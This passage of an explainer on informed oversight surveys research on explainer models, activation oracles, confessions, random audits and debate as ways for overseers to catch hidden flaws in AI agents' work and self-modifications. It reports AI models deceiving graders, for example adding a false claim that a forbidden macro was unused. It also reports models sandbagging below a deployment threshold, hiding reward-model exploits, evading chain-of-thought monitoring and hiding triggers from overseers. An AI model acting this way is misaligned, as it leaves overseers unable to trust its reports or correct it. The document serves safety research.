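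| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference descriptions (out of 100) | Prediction from whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

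The much larger model did worst, but improved a lot after the researchers trained a layer to convert the target's activations into its format. On whole activations, though, it still did worse than copying the description of the most similar direction in the training set, a method that scored 38.9. When the task was to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change if part of its internal state were replaced, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64 percent of the time and a trained Llama 54 percent.

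So Christiano's objection is largely right when C is unrelated to A, but the results suggest that starting C as a copy of A gets around it. A close relative of A seems to do about as well. However, informed oversight needs explanations of things the overseer cannot find out any other way. Li and colleagues needed existing interpretability methods to produce the reference answers, so their explainers learned to describe things researchers could already find out.

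### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if C reads A perfectly, it may still give the overseer a wrong answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imagined building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly, then carries it out.

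Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. But the predictor must account for the tampering to predict what the camera shows afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

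To train the reporter, engineers need questions with known answers. They can get these from easy cases, such as a vault run by a weak AI, where people will notice any clumsy tampering. Two kinds of reporter would do well on this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, which is correct in the easy cases. When clever tampering hides a theft from the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

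If people label 10,000 easy cases correctly, both reporters get all 10,000 right, so the training data can't distinguish them. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of the cases, the simulator still matches every label, while the translator is penalized for answering those 50 correctly.

Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, because they didn't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than an AI learns to fool them. One of them, the "builder", would propose a method, and another, the "breaker", would describe a plausible way for it to fail. They considered several ways to enrich the training data, and several ways to favour the translator when both reporters give the same answers, and concluded that none was sufficient.

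Most of the ideas from other people also ran into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. The organisation, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, grouped about 90 percent of the proposals by the counterexample that applied to each. It had already considered most of the approaches.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. The translator may even be easier to learn, because the predictor has already done most of the computation. But nobody can settle this from the reporter's score on the easy cases, and an overseer who has to approve a successor has little other evidence.

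### Models trained to explain activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something very like C. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. It receives activations from the target and a question in plain English. The software scales each activation to match the size of the oracle's internal state after its second layer and adds it to that state. The oracle then writes an answer.

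The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. Each example required an oracle to answer a question about hidden instructions that the target had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict nearby words from the activations. Training took only about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. When a model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracles identified the instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models. But a much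 simpler method, which gave the model an opening such as "The secret is" and let it continue, did better than the oracles on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could recover knowledge stored in a model's weights. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, showed each model only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food and other tastes. The oracles were right about 14 percent of the time for the openly available models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the openly available models answered more than 80 percent of such questions correctly. Their knowledge may not have been fully active when they saw only a name. An overseer would have the same difficulty with a fact that an agent learned in training but did not think about while producing its output.

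The oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced these errors with better training data and activations from several layers, but their oracles still frequently produced made-up answers. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time in their set-up. When they asked 10 times and accepted an answer only if at least 8 attempts agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted answers were right, but they had to discard about four cases in five.

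Bauer and colleagues also describe a problem called *text inversion*. An oracle can reconstruct the text that the target was reading and answer from that text alone. This closely resembles the human simulator. The oracle's answers appear to describe the target's computation but actually describe what a reader of the text would guess, and ordinary tests often fail to distinguish the two.

*Natural language autoencoders* avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words, z, and a second copy to reconstruct h from those words alone. Training minimises the average of

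‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the choice: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot directly check an explanation for accuracy.

Since people don't label the answers, training doesn't directly favour what a person would believe, or text that is true or readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries to keep the descriptions readable, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, so there was little sign of a private code. The descriptions usually got the general theme right, but they contained many false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly constant throughout training.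 For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned.

Using these explainers has an advantage over asking the agent itself, because nobody rewards them for making the agent look good. Developers could easily lose that advantage by lowering A's reward whenever C reported something bad. Training would then favour any change to A's internal state that stopped C from reporting it, whether or not A's behaviour improved.

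### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps are the easiest part of a model's computation to inspect because they are already in words. Bauer and colleagues found that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading them as by using an activation oracle.

A chain of thought can also leave out what decided the answer. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, then asked it whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer changed in about half the cases, but without special training the model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would become in 83 percent of cases.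 The experiment used direct questions rather than chains of thought, but earlier studies found that models also fail to mention decisive hints in their written reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning with its activations during safety and capability tests. On 10 of 16 tests, their explainer flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote down this suspicion. The explainer also flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, so small differences mean little. The researchers could not observe the model's real belief, so they tried to change it. The signs tended to become less frequent when they made the tests more realistic, and became more frequent when they pushed the model's internal state towards the idea of being tested.

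In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use a macro, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The explainer described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's written output didn't mention. A careful reader of the script could have found the macro, but the explanation would have shown an overseer where to look.

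Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

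### Reading a proposed successor

An overseer evaluating a self-modification has to understand both how the agent arrived at the proposal and how the resulting system will work, whereas evaluating a novel requires understanding only the computation that produced it.

When the coding agent proposes to retrain itself on 10,000 of its own solutions, an explainer that reads the agent's activations during the proposal may find nothing wrong, because the agent wrote the test-recognising code earlier, in separate runs. The overseer would have to inspect those runs too. Software could do this automatically, but an explainer that makes false claims at a substantial rate would produce many false alarms over 10,000 solutions.

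The overseer would then have to read the trial copy. The results are fairly encouraging, at least for a successor made by retraining. Activation oracles trained on an original model could read altered versions of it without further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed preferences of reward models, such as for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor using their explainer could discover the hidden motive without seeing the training data. But an explainer trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual habits and not the motive behind them.

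A successor with a new design is harder to inspect. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an explainer made for the old agent would explain the successor poorly, so engineers would have to build a new one, probably starting from a copy of the successor. They would then be relying on a model derived from the system they were trying to check.

Even a perfect explainer describes only computations that someone has run. The program with the stored SHA-256 value behaves normally on every input except the one its author chose, and its activations on the other inputs don't show what it would do on that one. If the proposing agent built such a trigger into its successor, the overseer's best chance would be to notice the mechanism or catch the agent choosing the input.

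Imperfect inspection can still reduce risk. If one approved change in 1,000 has a serious flaw, catching a fifth of the flaws raises the chance that 1,000 changes all go well from 37 to 45 percent. But on realistic tasks, none of the explainers described here has come close to the 99 percent detection rate that would make such a series safe.

Astra behaves better than Sol, but its reasoning is less revealing, so it is a real example of a new system that is harder to review than its predecessor. An overseer that scored only behaviour would always approve such a replacement.

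## Rewarding the agent for explaining itself

An agent that rewords an old novel could tell the overseer which book it used, so the overseer wouldn't have to inspect any computation to find out. But an agent rewarded only by the overseer's score loses reward by telling. In his 2016 post, Christiano considered rewarding the agent for the report as well.

### Paying for information

The agent now produces the work, y, and an explanation, z, which should tell the overseer what the agent knows about the work. The reward is

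B(x, y, z) + λ·Info(x, y, z).

B is the score the overseer gives after reading the explanation. Info measures how much the overseer learns from the explanation about the work's true value, for instance by how far the overseer's estimate moves. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of information relative to score.

Suppose the agent can write an original story, borrow from a better writer and hide the sources, or borrow and list the sources. The numbers below are invented.

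| Option | B | Info | Total if λ is 0.5 | Total if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Borrowed, sources hidden | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Borrowed, sources listed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Listing the sources lowers the agent's score by 0.65 and adds an information reward of 0.90λ, so the agent benefits only if λ is above 0.65/0.90, or about 0.72. Below that, the agent borrows and hides the sources. Original work is never the best option, because hidden borrowing scores 0.05 more and neither receives any information reward.

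At a high λ, the agent borrows a story because borrowing gives it something to disclose. The overseer learns that the story is borrowed, but the user still doesn't get an original one.

The sum fails because Info is 0 both when the work needs no explanation and when the agent has withheld one, so no choice of λ can separate the two cases. A penalty for withholding would separate them, but the overseer would first have to know that the agent had withheld something.

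Rewarding accuracy instead of quantity works only if the overseer can tell a true report of "nothing to disclose" from a false one. Suppose the agent earns λ for any true report, including a true report that it has nothing to disclose. Original work then totals 0.90 + λ, borrowing with listed sources totals 0.30 + λ, and hidden borrowing with a false report totals 0.95. Original work scores highest whenever λ is above 0.05. But if the overseer can't tell the true report from the false one, both earn the same reward, and hidden borrowing again scores 0.05 more than original work.

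Researchers can avoid this difficulty when they create the hidden fact themselves. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says he wants to be helpful. If the question says he "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that he wants to take credit. The researchers rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer and left it out when it hadn't.

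In two models with 8 billion weights each, the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The reward was necessary, since models trained only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer learned to do so but still failed to mention it in their explanations. The method requires knowing which word to vary, and an overseer reading a manuscript doesn't know what to vary.

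### Training the work and the explanation separately

Christiano's repair was to train y only on B and z only on Info. To see what this changes, let g_y be the adjustment to the agent's weights that makes the chosen work more likely, and g_z the adjustment that makes the chosen explanation more likely. A standard reinforcement learning method multiplies these adjustments by the reward, so under the sum the average update is

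E[(B + λ·Info) × (g_y + g_z)].

Multiplying this out gives four terms. B·g_z trains the agent to write explanations that raise its score, which means leaving out the sources. λ·Info·g_y trains it to choose work that gives it a lot to disclose. The repair drops both terms and keeps

E[B·g_y + λ·Info·g_z].

In the story example, this can work. When the explanations list the sources, borrowing scores 0.30 and original work scores 0.90, so training favours original work. This holds even if the explanations often omit the sources. If they list them with probability q, borrowing scores 0.95 − 0.65q on average, which is below 0.90 when q is above 1/13, or about 8 percent.

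Christiano still doubted this repair, which could fail in two ways. First, the remaining terms do not generally push the weights to maximize any single quantity, so training may not end with good work and good explanations. Second, the choice of work still depends on a score that the explanation can lower. If the agent knows 20 ways to borrow and can explain 19 of them, training steers it towards the one it cannot explain, which still scores 0.95.

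Finally, one network produces both outputs, so an update meant for one can change the other. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers. They then trained only on the text of the explanations. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards those records, but they did not measure this drift.

Separate weights remove this last problem. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the explaining part of a model into a small set of extra weights. They keep these weights switched off while the model answers, then switch them on to review the answer. The reviewer can use the model's knowledge but cannot influence its behavior.

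They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases of a reward model and to deny doing so. The model admitted to none of its biased answers without the extra weights, but with them it flagged 96.6 percent of those answers and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the clean ones. An ordinary model of the same type, reading the same answers, flagged only 46.1 percent of the biased ones. Since the biases were fictional, the difference suggests that the reviewer used knowledge stored in the model's weights. The reviewer also described the bias correctly in many of its reviews.

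These are the best results from several prompts, and the researchers trained each version only once. The reviewer was also poor at noticing made-up statistics unless it had been trained on examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, and so have nothing to report.

They also warn that if someone who had seen only the answer could have written the example reviews in the training data, the reviewer would most easily learn to imitate such an outsider, much like the human simulator in the SmartVault. To prevent this, they had another model write the reviews with access to answers given under neutral instructions and under instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, along with labels showing which was which.

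### An overseer that remembers

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), kept the sum but changed both parts. The overseer scores the work before reading its explanation, using everything it has learned from earlier explanations. Info covers only what the overseer could not already have worked out.

With λ at 1 and the numbers from the story example, the first time the agent borrows, listing its sources earns it 0.95 for the story and 0.90 for the explanation, a total of 1.85. Hiding the sources earns only 0.95, so the agent discloses the trick. The next time it borrows this way, the overseer recognises the trick and gives the story 0.30, and the explanation earns nothing because it contains nothing new. Original work now earns more, at 0.90. Each story is a separate training episode, so the agent has no incentive to do badly in one to do better in a later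 one.

Saunders's proposal assumes that explanations *generalise*, meaning that an explanation of one bad output helps the overseer catch others. For example, the overseer could use a description of the rewriting scheme to catch many copies, rather than just the one exposed by the copied book's title. The overseer can also watch more closely for similar tricks, or search records of the agent's computation for signs that accompanied the original trick.

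Saunders names several weaknesses in this method. Training becomes harder because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. An agent may also learn a trick before it learns to explain it, and until then nobody can tell that it is misbehaving. The method also doesn't help with tricks that have no general explanation.

In that last case it may even do harm. In the task of choosing a string that does *not* equal f(111x), a cheating agent can reveal its x, but the overseer learns nothing from this about the next x. Because every confession is new information, the same rewards would let the agent cheat, confess and receive 1.85 every time, compared with only 1.20 under the original sum.

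In the *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders replaces the written explanation with a working program. The agent has to alter data, such as photographs of faces, so that it stays close to the original but nobody can work out a sensitive fact from it, such as each person's age. The overseer gets the altered data with the right answers for half of each batch and tries to predict the answers for the other half. The agent's reward increases as the overseer's predictions get worse. But Saunders also rewards the agent for leaving the fact in the data in a hidden form that its own network can read, which gives it a reason to deceive.

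The agent can calculate exactly how a small change to the data affects its own network, but it must learn by trial and error what fools the overseer. Its network serves as the explanation, and it chooses how honest to be by choosing how much noise to add to the overseer's copy. A commenter on the *Proposal* thought such copies would be useful for oversight only after further advances in transparency. Saunders reported no experiment with the toy model or with his remembering overseer.

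### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method close to Christiano's repair. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after each answer. The confession lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps its reward for cheating and can receive more reward for admitting it.

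The reward model can't verify whether the answer met its instructions, so a false confession might also score well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honest confessions to score better. On a hard programming task, a model may have a 10 percent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 percent chance of passing them by cheating, so training favours cheating. Suppose that falsely denying the cheating in the confession also succeeds half the time. A model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If the reward model accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the truth earns more reward.

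Checking one stated fault is also easier than searching a whole answer for faults, as it was in the string and picture tasks.

OpenAI's researchers tested this reasoning by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted this. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

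Across several tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. If this is a share of all answers, the share of bad answers that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if half of the answers broke the instructions, that share would be 8.8 percent. According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

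Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to name its misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an objective. But confessions got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model reads a notice that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50 percent. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

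A confession also covers only what its format asks for. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. When they gave a monitoring model confessions instead of chains of thought, it did worse in many cases, although those tests mostly measured the influence of hints and biases. However, confessions worked even when the model answered without any written reasoning, so they might remain useful if chains of thought become less informative.

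### How far confessions answer the 2016 doubt

In Christiano's repair, the overseer reads the explanation before scoring the work. In confession training, the confession doesn't affect the answer's score, so the model gains nothing by choosing work whose faults are hard to explain. This removes one of the repair's weaknesses, but it also removes the pressure to do honest work. In the story example, hidden borrowing still scores 0.95, against 0.90 for honest work, so the agent learns to borrow and then confess every time. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

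| Method | Score for the work | Reward for the explanation | What the agent learns in the story example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B + λ·Info | After reading the explanation | Added to the score | To borrow, and to list sources only if λ is above 0.72 |
| Christiano's repair | After reading the explanation | Trains only the explanation | To write original work, unless it finds borrowing it cannot explain |
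| Saunders's overseer | Before reading it, but with earlier ones in mind | Added to the score, for new information only | To disclose each trick once, then write original work |
| Confessions | Without the confession | Trains only the confession | To borrow and confess |

Developers could use what they learn from confessions to fix the tests or the grader. Cheating would then stop benefiting the agent, much as it does under Saunders's remembering overseer. The same limit would apply, since a confession has to reveal something that helps with later cases.

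The incentive to confess is weakest for the faults that an overseer most needs to hear about. Suppose a flaw is so subtle that the reward model would notice it unaided only once in 100 times, and its true explanation is so technical that the reward model rejects it once in 10. Silence then succeeds 99 percent of the time and honesty only 90 percent. A miscounted sentence or a hacked test is easy to verify once the model points it out, so the experiments say little about such flaws. A confession that reports no fault at all can be as hard to check as the answer itself. (A rival model with a reward for finding faults might supply what the confession leaves out.)

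Honesty learned on easy questions might carry over to difficult ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted this when asked. They then gave it longer tasks with an aim they told it to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

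The original model always denied having a secret aim. After the training, it admitted to one in almost every run that had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of the runs that didn't. When asked a series of questions, it revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. But it remained just as likely to carry out the secret aim.

This is a large step from school facts to secret aims, but the aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read. A model that acquires an aim in training has no such text to repeat. The model that Dietz and colleagues tested had learned its biases in training, so their result is more relevant to informed oversight.

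### Explaining a proposed self-modification

Unlike a confession, which describes an answer the model has just given, an explanation of a self-modification has to predict how the successor will behave. OpenAI's list of objectives, assessments and uncertainties is a reasonable starting point, and the case of the coding agent that wants to retrain itself on 10,000 of its own solutions suggests what else to include.

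The agent would have to describe where the training data came from and which solutions recognise the supplied tests. Since it wrote the solutions in earlier runs, developers would do better to ask for a confession after each run and attach it to the data. If 300 solutions recognise the tests and the confessions expose 270 of them, 30 remain undetected, but the developers know from the confessions what to search for.

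The explanation should also include predictions that can fail. The trial copy's benchmark score rose from 70 to 76 percent. An agent that knows about the flawed solutions should predict a smaller gain on new tests that work differently. If it predicts 76 percent on those tests and the trial copy gets 71, that is a good reason to delay approval, because either the explanation left something out or the agent did not understand the change.

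The overseer also needs to know how the change affects oversight itself, including whether the successor's reasoning will be harder to follow, whether existing inspection tools will still work on it, and whether anything that would detect or undo a mistake is affected. It needs to know whether the successor will still confess as well. Retraining could weaken that habit without lowering any benchmark score, so developers should give the trial copy tasks that tempt it to cheat in ways they already know about, and check whether it reports the cheating.

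The agent should state why it proposes this change over the alternatives it considered. The sandbagging result suggests this explanation will be the least reliable part, since the model's confessions often described what it had done but not why.

Developers also have to separate the agent's reward from their decision to approve or reject a change. If they reward only approved changes and reject every change whose flaws the agent discloses, the agent loses its reward by disclosing flaws. They can instead reward an honest account of a bad proposal and still reject the proposal. The agent then has no incentive to hide flaws for the sake of reward. But if training has led it to pursue the change itself, it still has a reason to hide them, because a rejection would defeat its aim.

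## Rare deep checks and opposing critics

If an agent won't disclose a flaw in its own work, the overseer has to get the evidence elsewhere. It can search at random and punish the agent heavily if it finds a flaw, or it can reward a rival agent for finding one.

### Checks that rarely succeed

If a manuscript is copied from one of a million books, a reader who compares it with one of those books at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the source. *Improbable Oversight*, in which Saunders applied random checks to the oracle model, relies on checks that rarely succeed. The overseer draws a piece of *advice*, such as "compare it with this book", from a set that is sure to contain at least one piece that would expose the agent. If the advice exposes a bad output, the agent receives a penalty that is larger the less likely the check was to succeed. Jeremy Bentham recommended the same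 principle for criminal punishment in 1789.

Let q be the chance that the check exposes a bad output. With ordinary scores between 0 and 1, a simple version of the modified reward is

B(y) if the check finds nothing, and −1/q if it exposes a bad output.

A bad output's average score is then (1 − q)·B(y) − 1, which is always below zero, while a good output keeps its ordinary score. The overseer doesn't need to know q exactly. If it draws from N equally likely pieces of advice, q is at least 1/N, so a penalty of N is large enough.

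More generally, the check deters cheating only if

q × P > g,

where g is what the agent gains by cheating undetected and P is how much worse off it is when caught. In the oracle model, the advice is a guess at the 80-bit string z behind the agent's shortcut.

| Check on a cheating output | Chance of exposing it | Penalty needed if cheating gains 0.1 | Average wait for a detection at 1,000 cheating outputs a second |
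|---|---|---|---|
| Compare it with 1,000 of a million books | 1 in 1,000 | More than 100 | 1 second |
| Compare it with one of a million books | 1 in a million | More than 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| Guess z | 1 in 2^80 | More than 1.2 × 10^23 | 38 trillion years |

An agent that takes the oracle shortcut would never receive the penalty in ordinary training, so it would learn to cheat. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent can correctly model the modified reward. The agent has to know about a penalty it has never received and give the right weight to a chance of about 10^−24, because the penalty doesn't deter an agent that treats such chances as zero.

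False alarms also become very damaging. Suppose the penalty is 100,000 points and the overseer wrongly flags one in 10,000 honest manuscripts as plagiarized. The agent then loses an average of 10 points per honest manuscript to false alarms, when the best possible score is 1.

For plagiarism, the advice is a list of books, but the overseer also needs advice for kinds of concealment that nobody has thought of. Saunders suggests sampling locations in a record of the agent's memory, if a forbidden action would be visible at one of them. The overseer could also sample from all texts below some length. Most would be gibberish, which it could ignore, but some might persuade it that a safe action was forbidden.

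The overseer also needs a general rule for what to forbid. One rule forbids an output if some explanation would make it look worse than it did at first. A milder rule lets the agent attach its own report, and forbids the output only if another explanation would make it look worse than the report did. Under this rule, an agent that has already admitted a flaw is not penalized for it.

An agent that doesn't know whether its work is forbidden may respond badly to this scheme. Saunders imagines one choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and an essay on an obscure blog post. It hasn't read the whole library, so either essay might accidentally resemble an existing book. Suppose each essay has a 2 percent chance of doing so, but the Shakespeare essay would then resemble ten books and the blog essay only one. A random check is ten times as likely to expose the Shakespeare essay, so the agent writes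 about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer work whose faults, if any, are hard to detect.

A penalty tailored to each output would fix this. If r is the chance that an output is forbidden, and the overseer sets the penalty at k/q using the q for that output, the expected loss is r × q × (k/q) = rk. The agent then has a reason to avoid forbidden outputs but gains nothing by making them harder to detect. Saunders acknowledges that overseers will seldom know q for each output. A low estimate of q still deters actions that the agent knows are forbidden, but only partly removes the distortion.

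### Rewarding unpredictable outputs

When many outputs get the same high score, nothing stops an agent from settling on the bad ones. In *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, Jessica Taylor proposed rewarding the agent for spreading its choices widely. In the simplest version, it maximizes

E[B(y)] + α·H,

where H is the *entropy* of its outputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and α sets the weight of entropy relative to score. The sum has a single best solution, in which the probability of each output is proportional to e^(B(y)/α). Outputs with equal scores are then equally likely.

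When the task is to choose a string that does *not* equal f(111x), an honest agent that flips 256 coins produces output with 256 bits of entropy, while a cheating agent that starts from a 100-bit x produces output with at most 100. The new reward favours the honest agent only if someone can measure the entropy. Christiano replied that measuring it was the most fundamental difficulty. A second model trained to estimate entropy would see the same random-looking strings as the overseer, so it could not tell the two agents apart.

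Taylor then suggested that the agent output a probability for each successive bit and let the training software draw the bit. This makes the entropy easy to calculate and is close to Arbital's idea of provably random outputs, but anything more structured than coin flips may be hard to produce this way. Taylor also sketched a version in which the agent works through reversible steps, but agreed with Christiano that it would fail on an example with a one-way function.

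Even a perfect measurement of entropy would help only if bad outputs were rare among the high-scoring ones. Christiano pointed out that good plans may be tightly constrained, while a plan with one subtle bug can vary freely in all its other steps. If 1,000 sound plans and a million flawed ones get the same score, an agent that chooses among them uniformly at random picks a flawed plan 99.9 percent of the time. Changes to an AI system are probably more like these plans than like random strings.

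### A rival with a reason to look

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents to argue against each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss. If one agent borrowed a story, it would lower its own score by naming the source, but its opponent would win by naming it.

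The person judging can check one disputed point instead of the whole output. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one agent that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the installed version is different. The judge now has to check only which version is installed.

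If each round halves the part of an argument in dispute, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can in principle settle problems far beyond its own ability this way. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw.

A real rival may not be able to show that a string equals f(111x). If it hasn't seen the agent's computation, it faces the same hopeless search for x as the overseer. The novel is a more hopeful case, because a rival trained on the same books may recognise the source even if the overseer has never read it. Debate gives the rival a reason to reveal what it knows, but doesn't ensure that it knows what the agent knows.

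### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which can't tailor its answers to the dispute because it doesn't know which part of the argument was disputed.

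They had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test proves that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by choosing a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, so it can only object that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof that the quick test works.

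Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims in trees that the researchers had expanded less than halfway. When the debaters reached a claim simple enough to judge, they might disagree only about whether it was certain or 96 percent likely, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side.

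Judges can therefore trust a long argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. If one step in a million-step argument is wrong and the judge checks 100 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 10,000. A large penalty for a wrong step might deter deliberate deception, but it would also punish an honest debater for a mistake.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the written argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

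### Betting on where the mistake is

In the 2025 protocol, one agent, the *prover*, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

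In each round, the software compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its probabilities for the claim's parts. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities for the parts.

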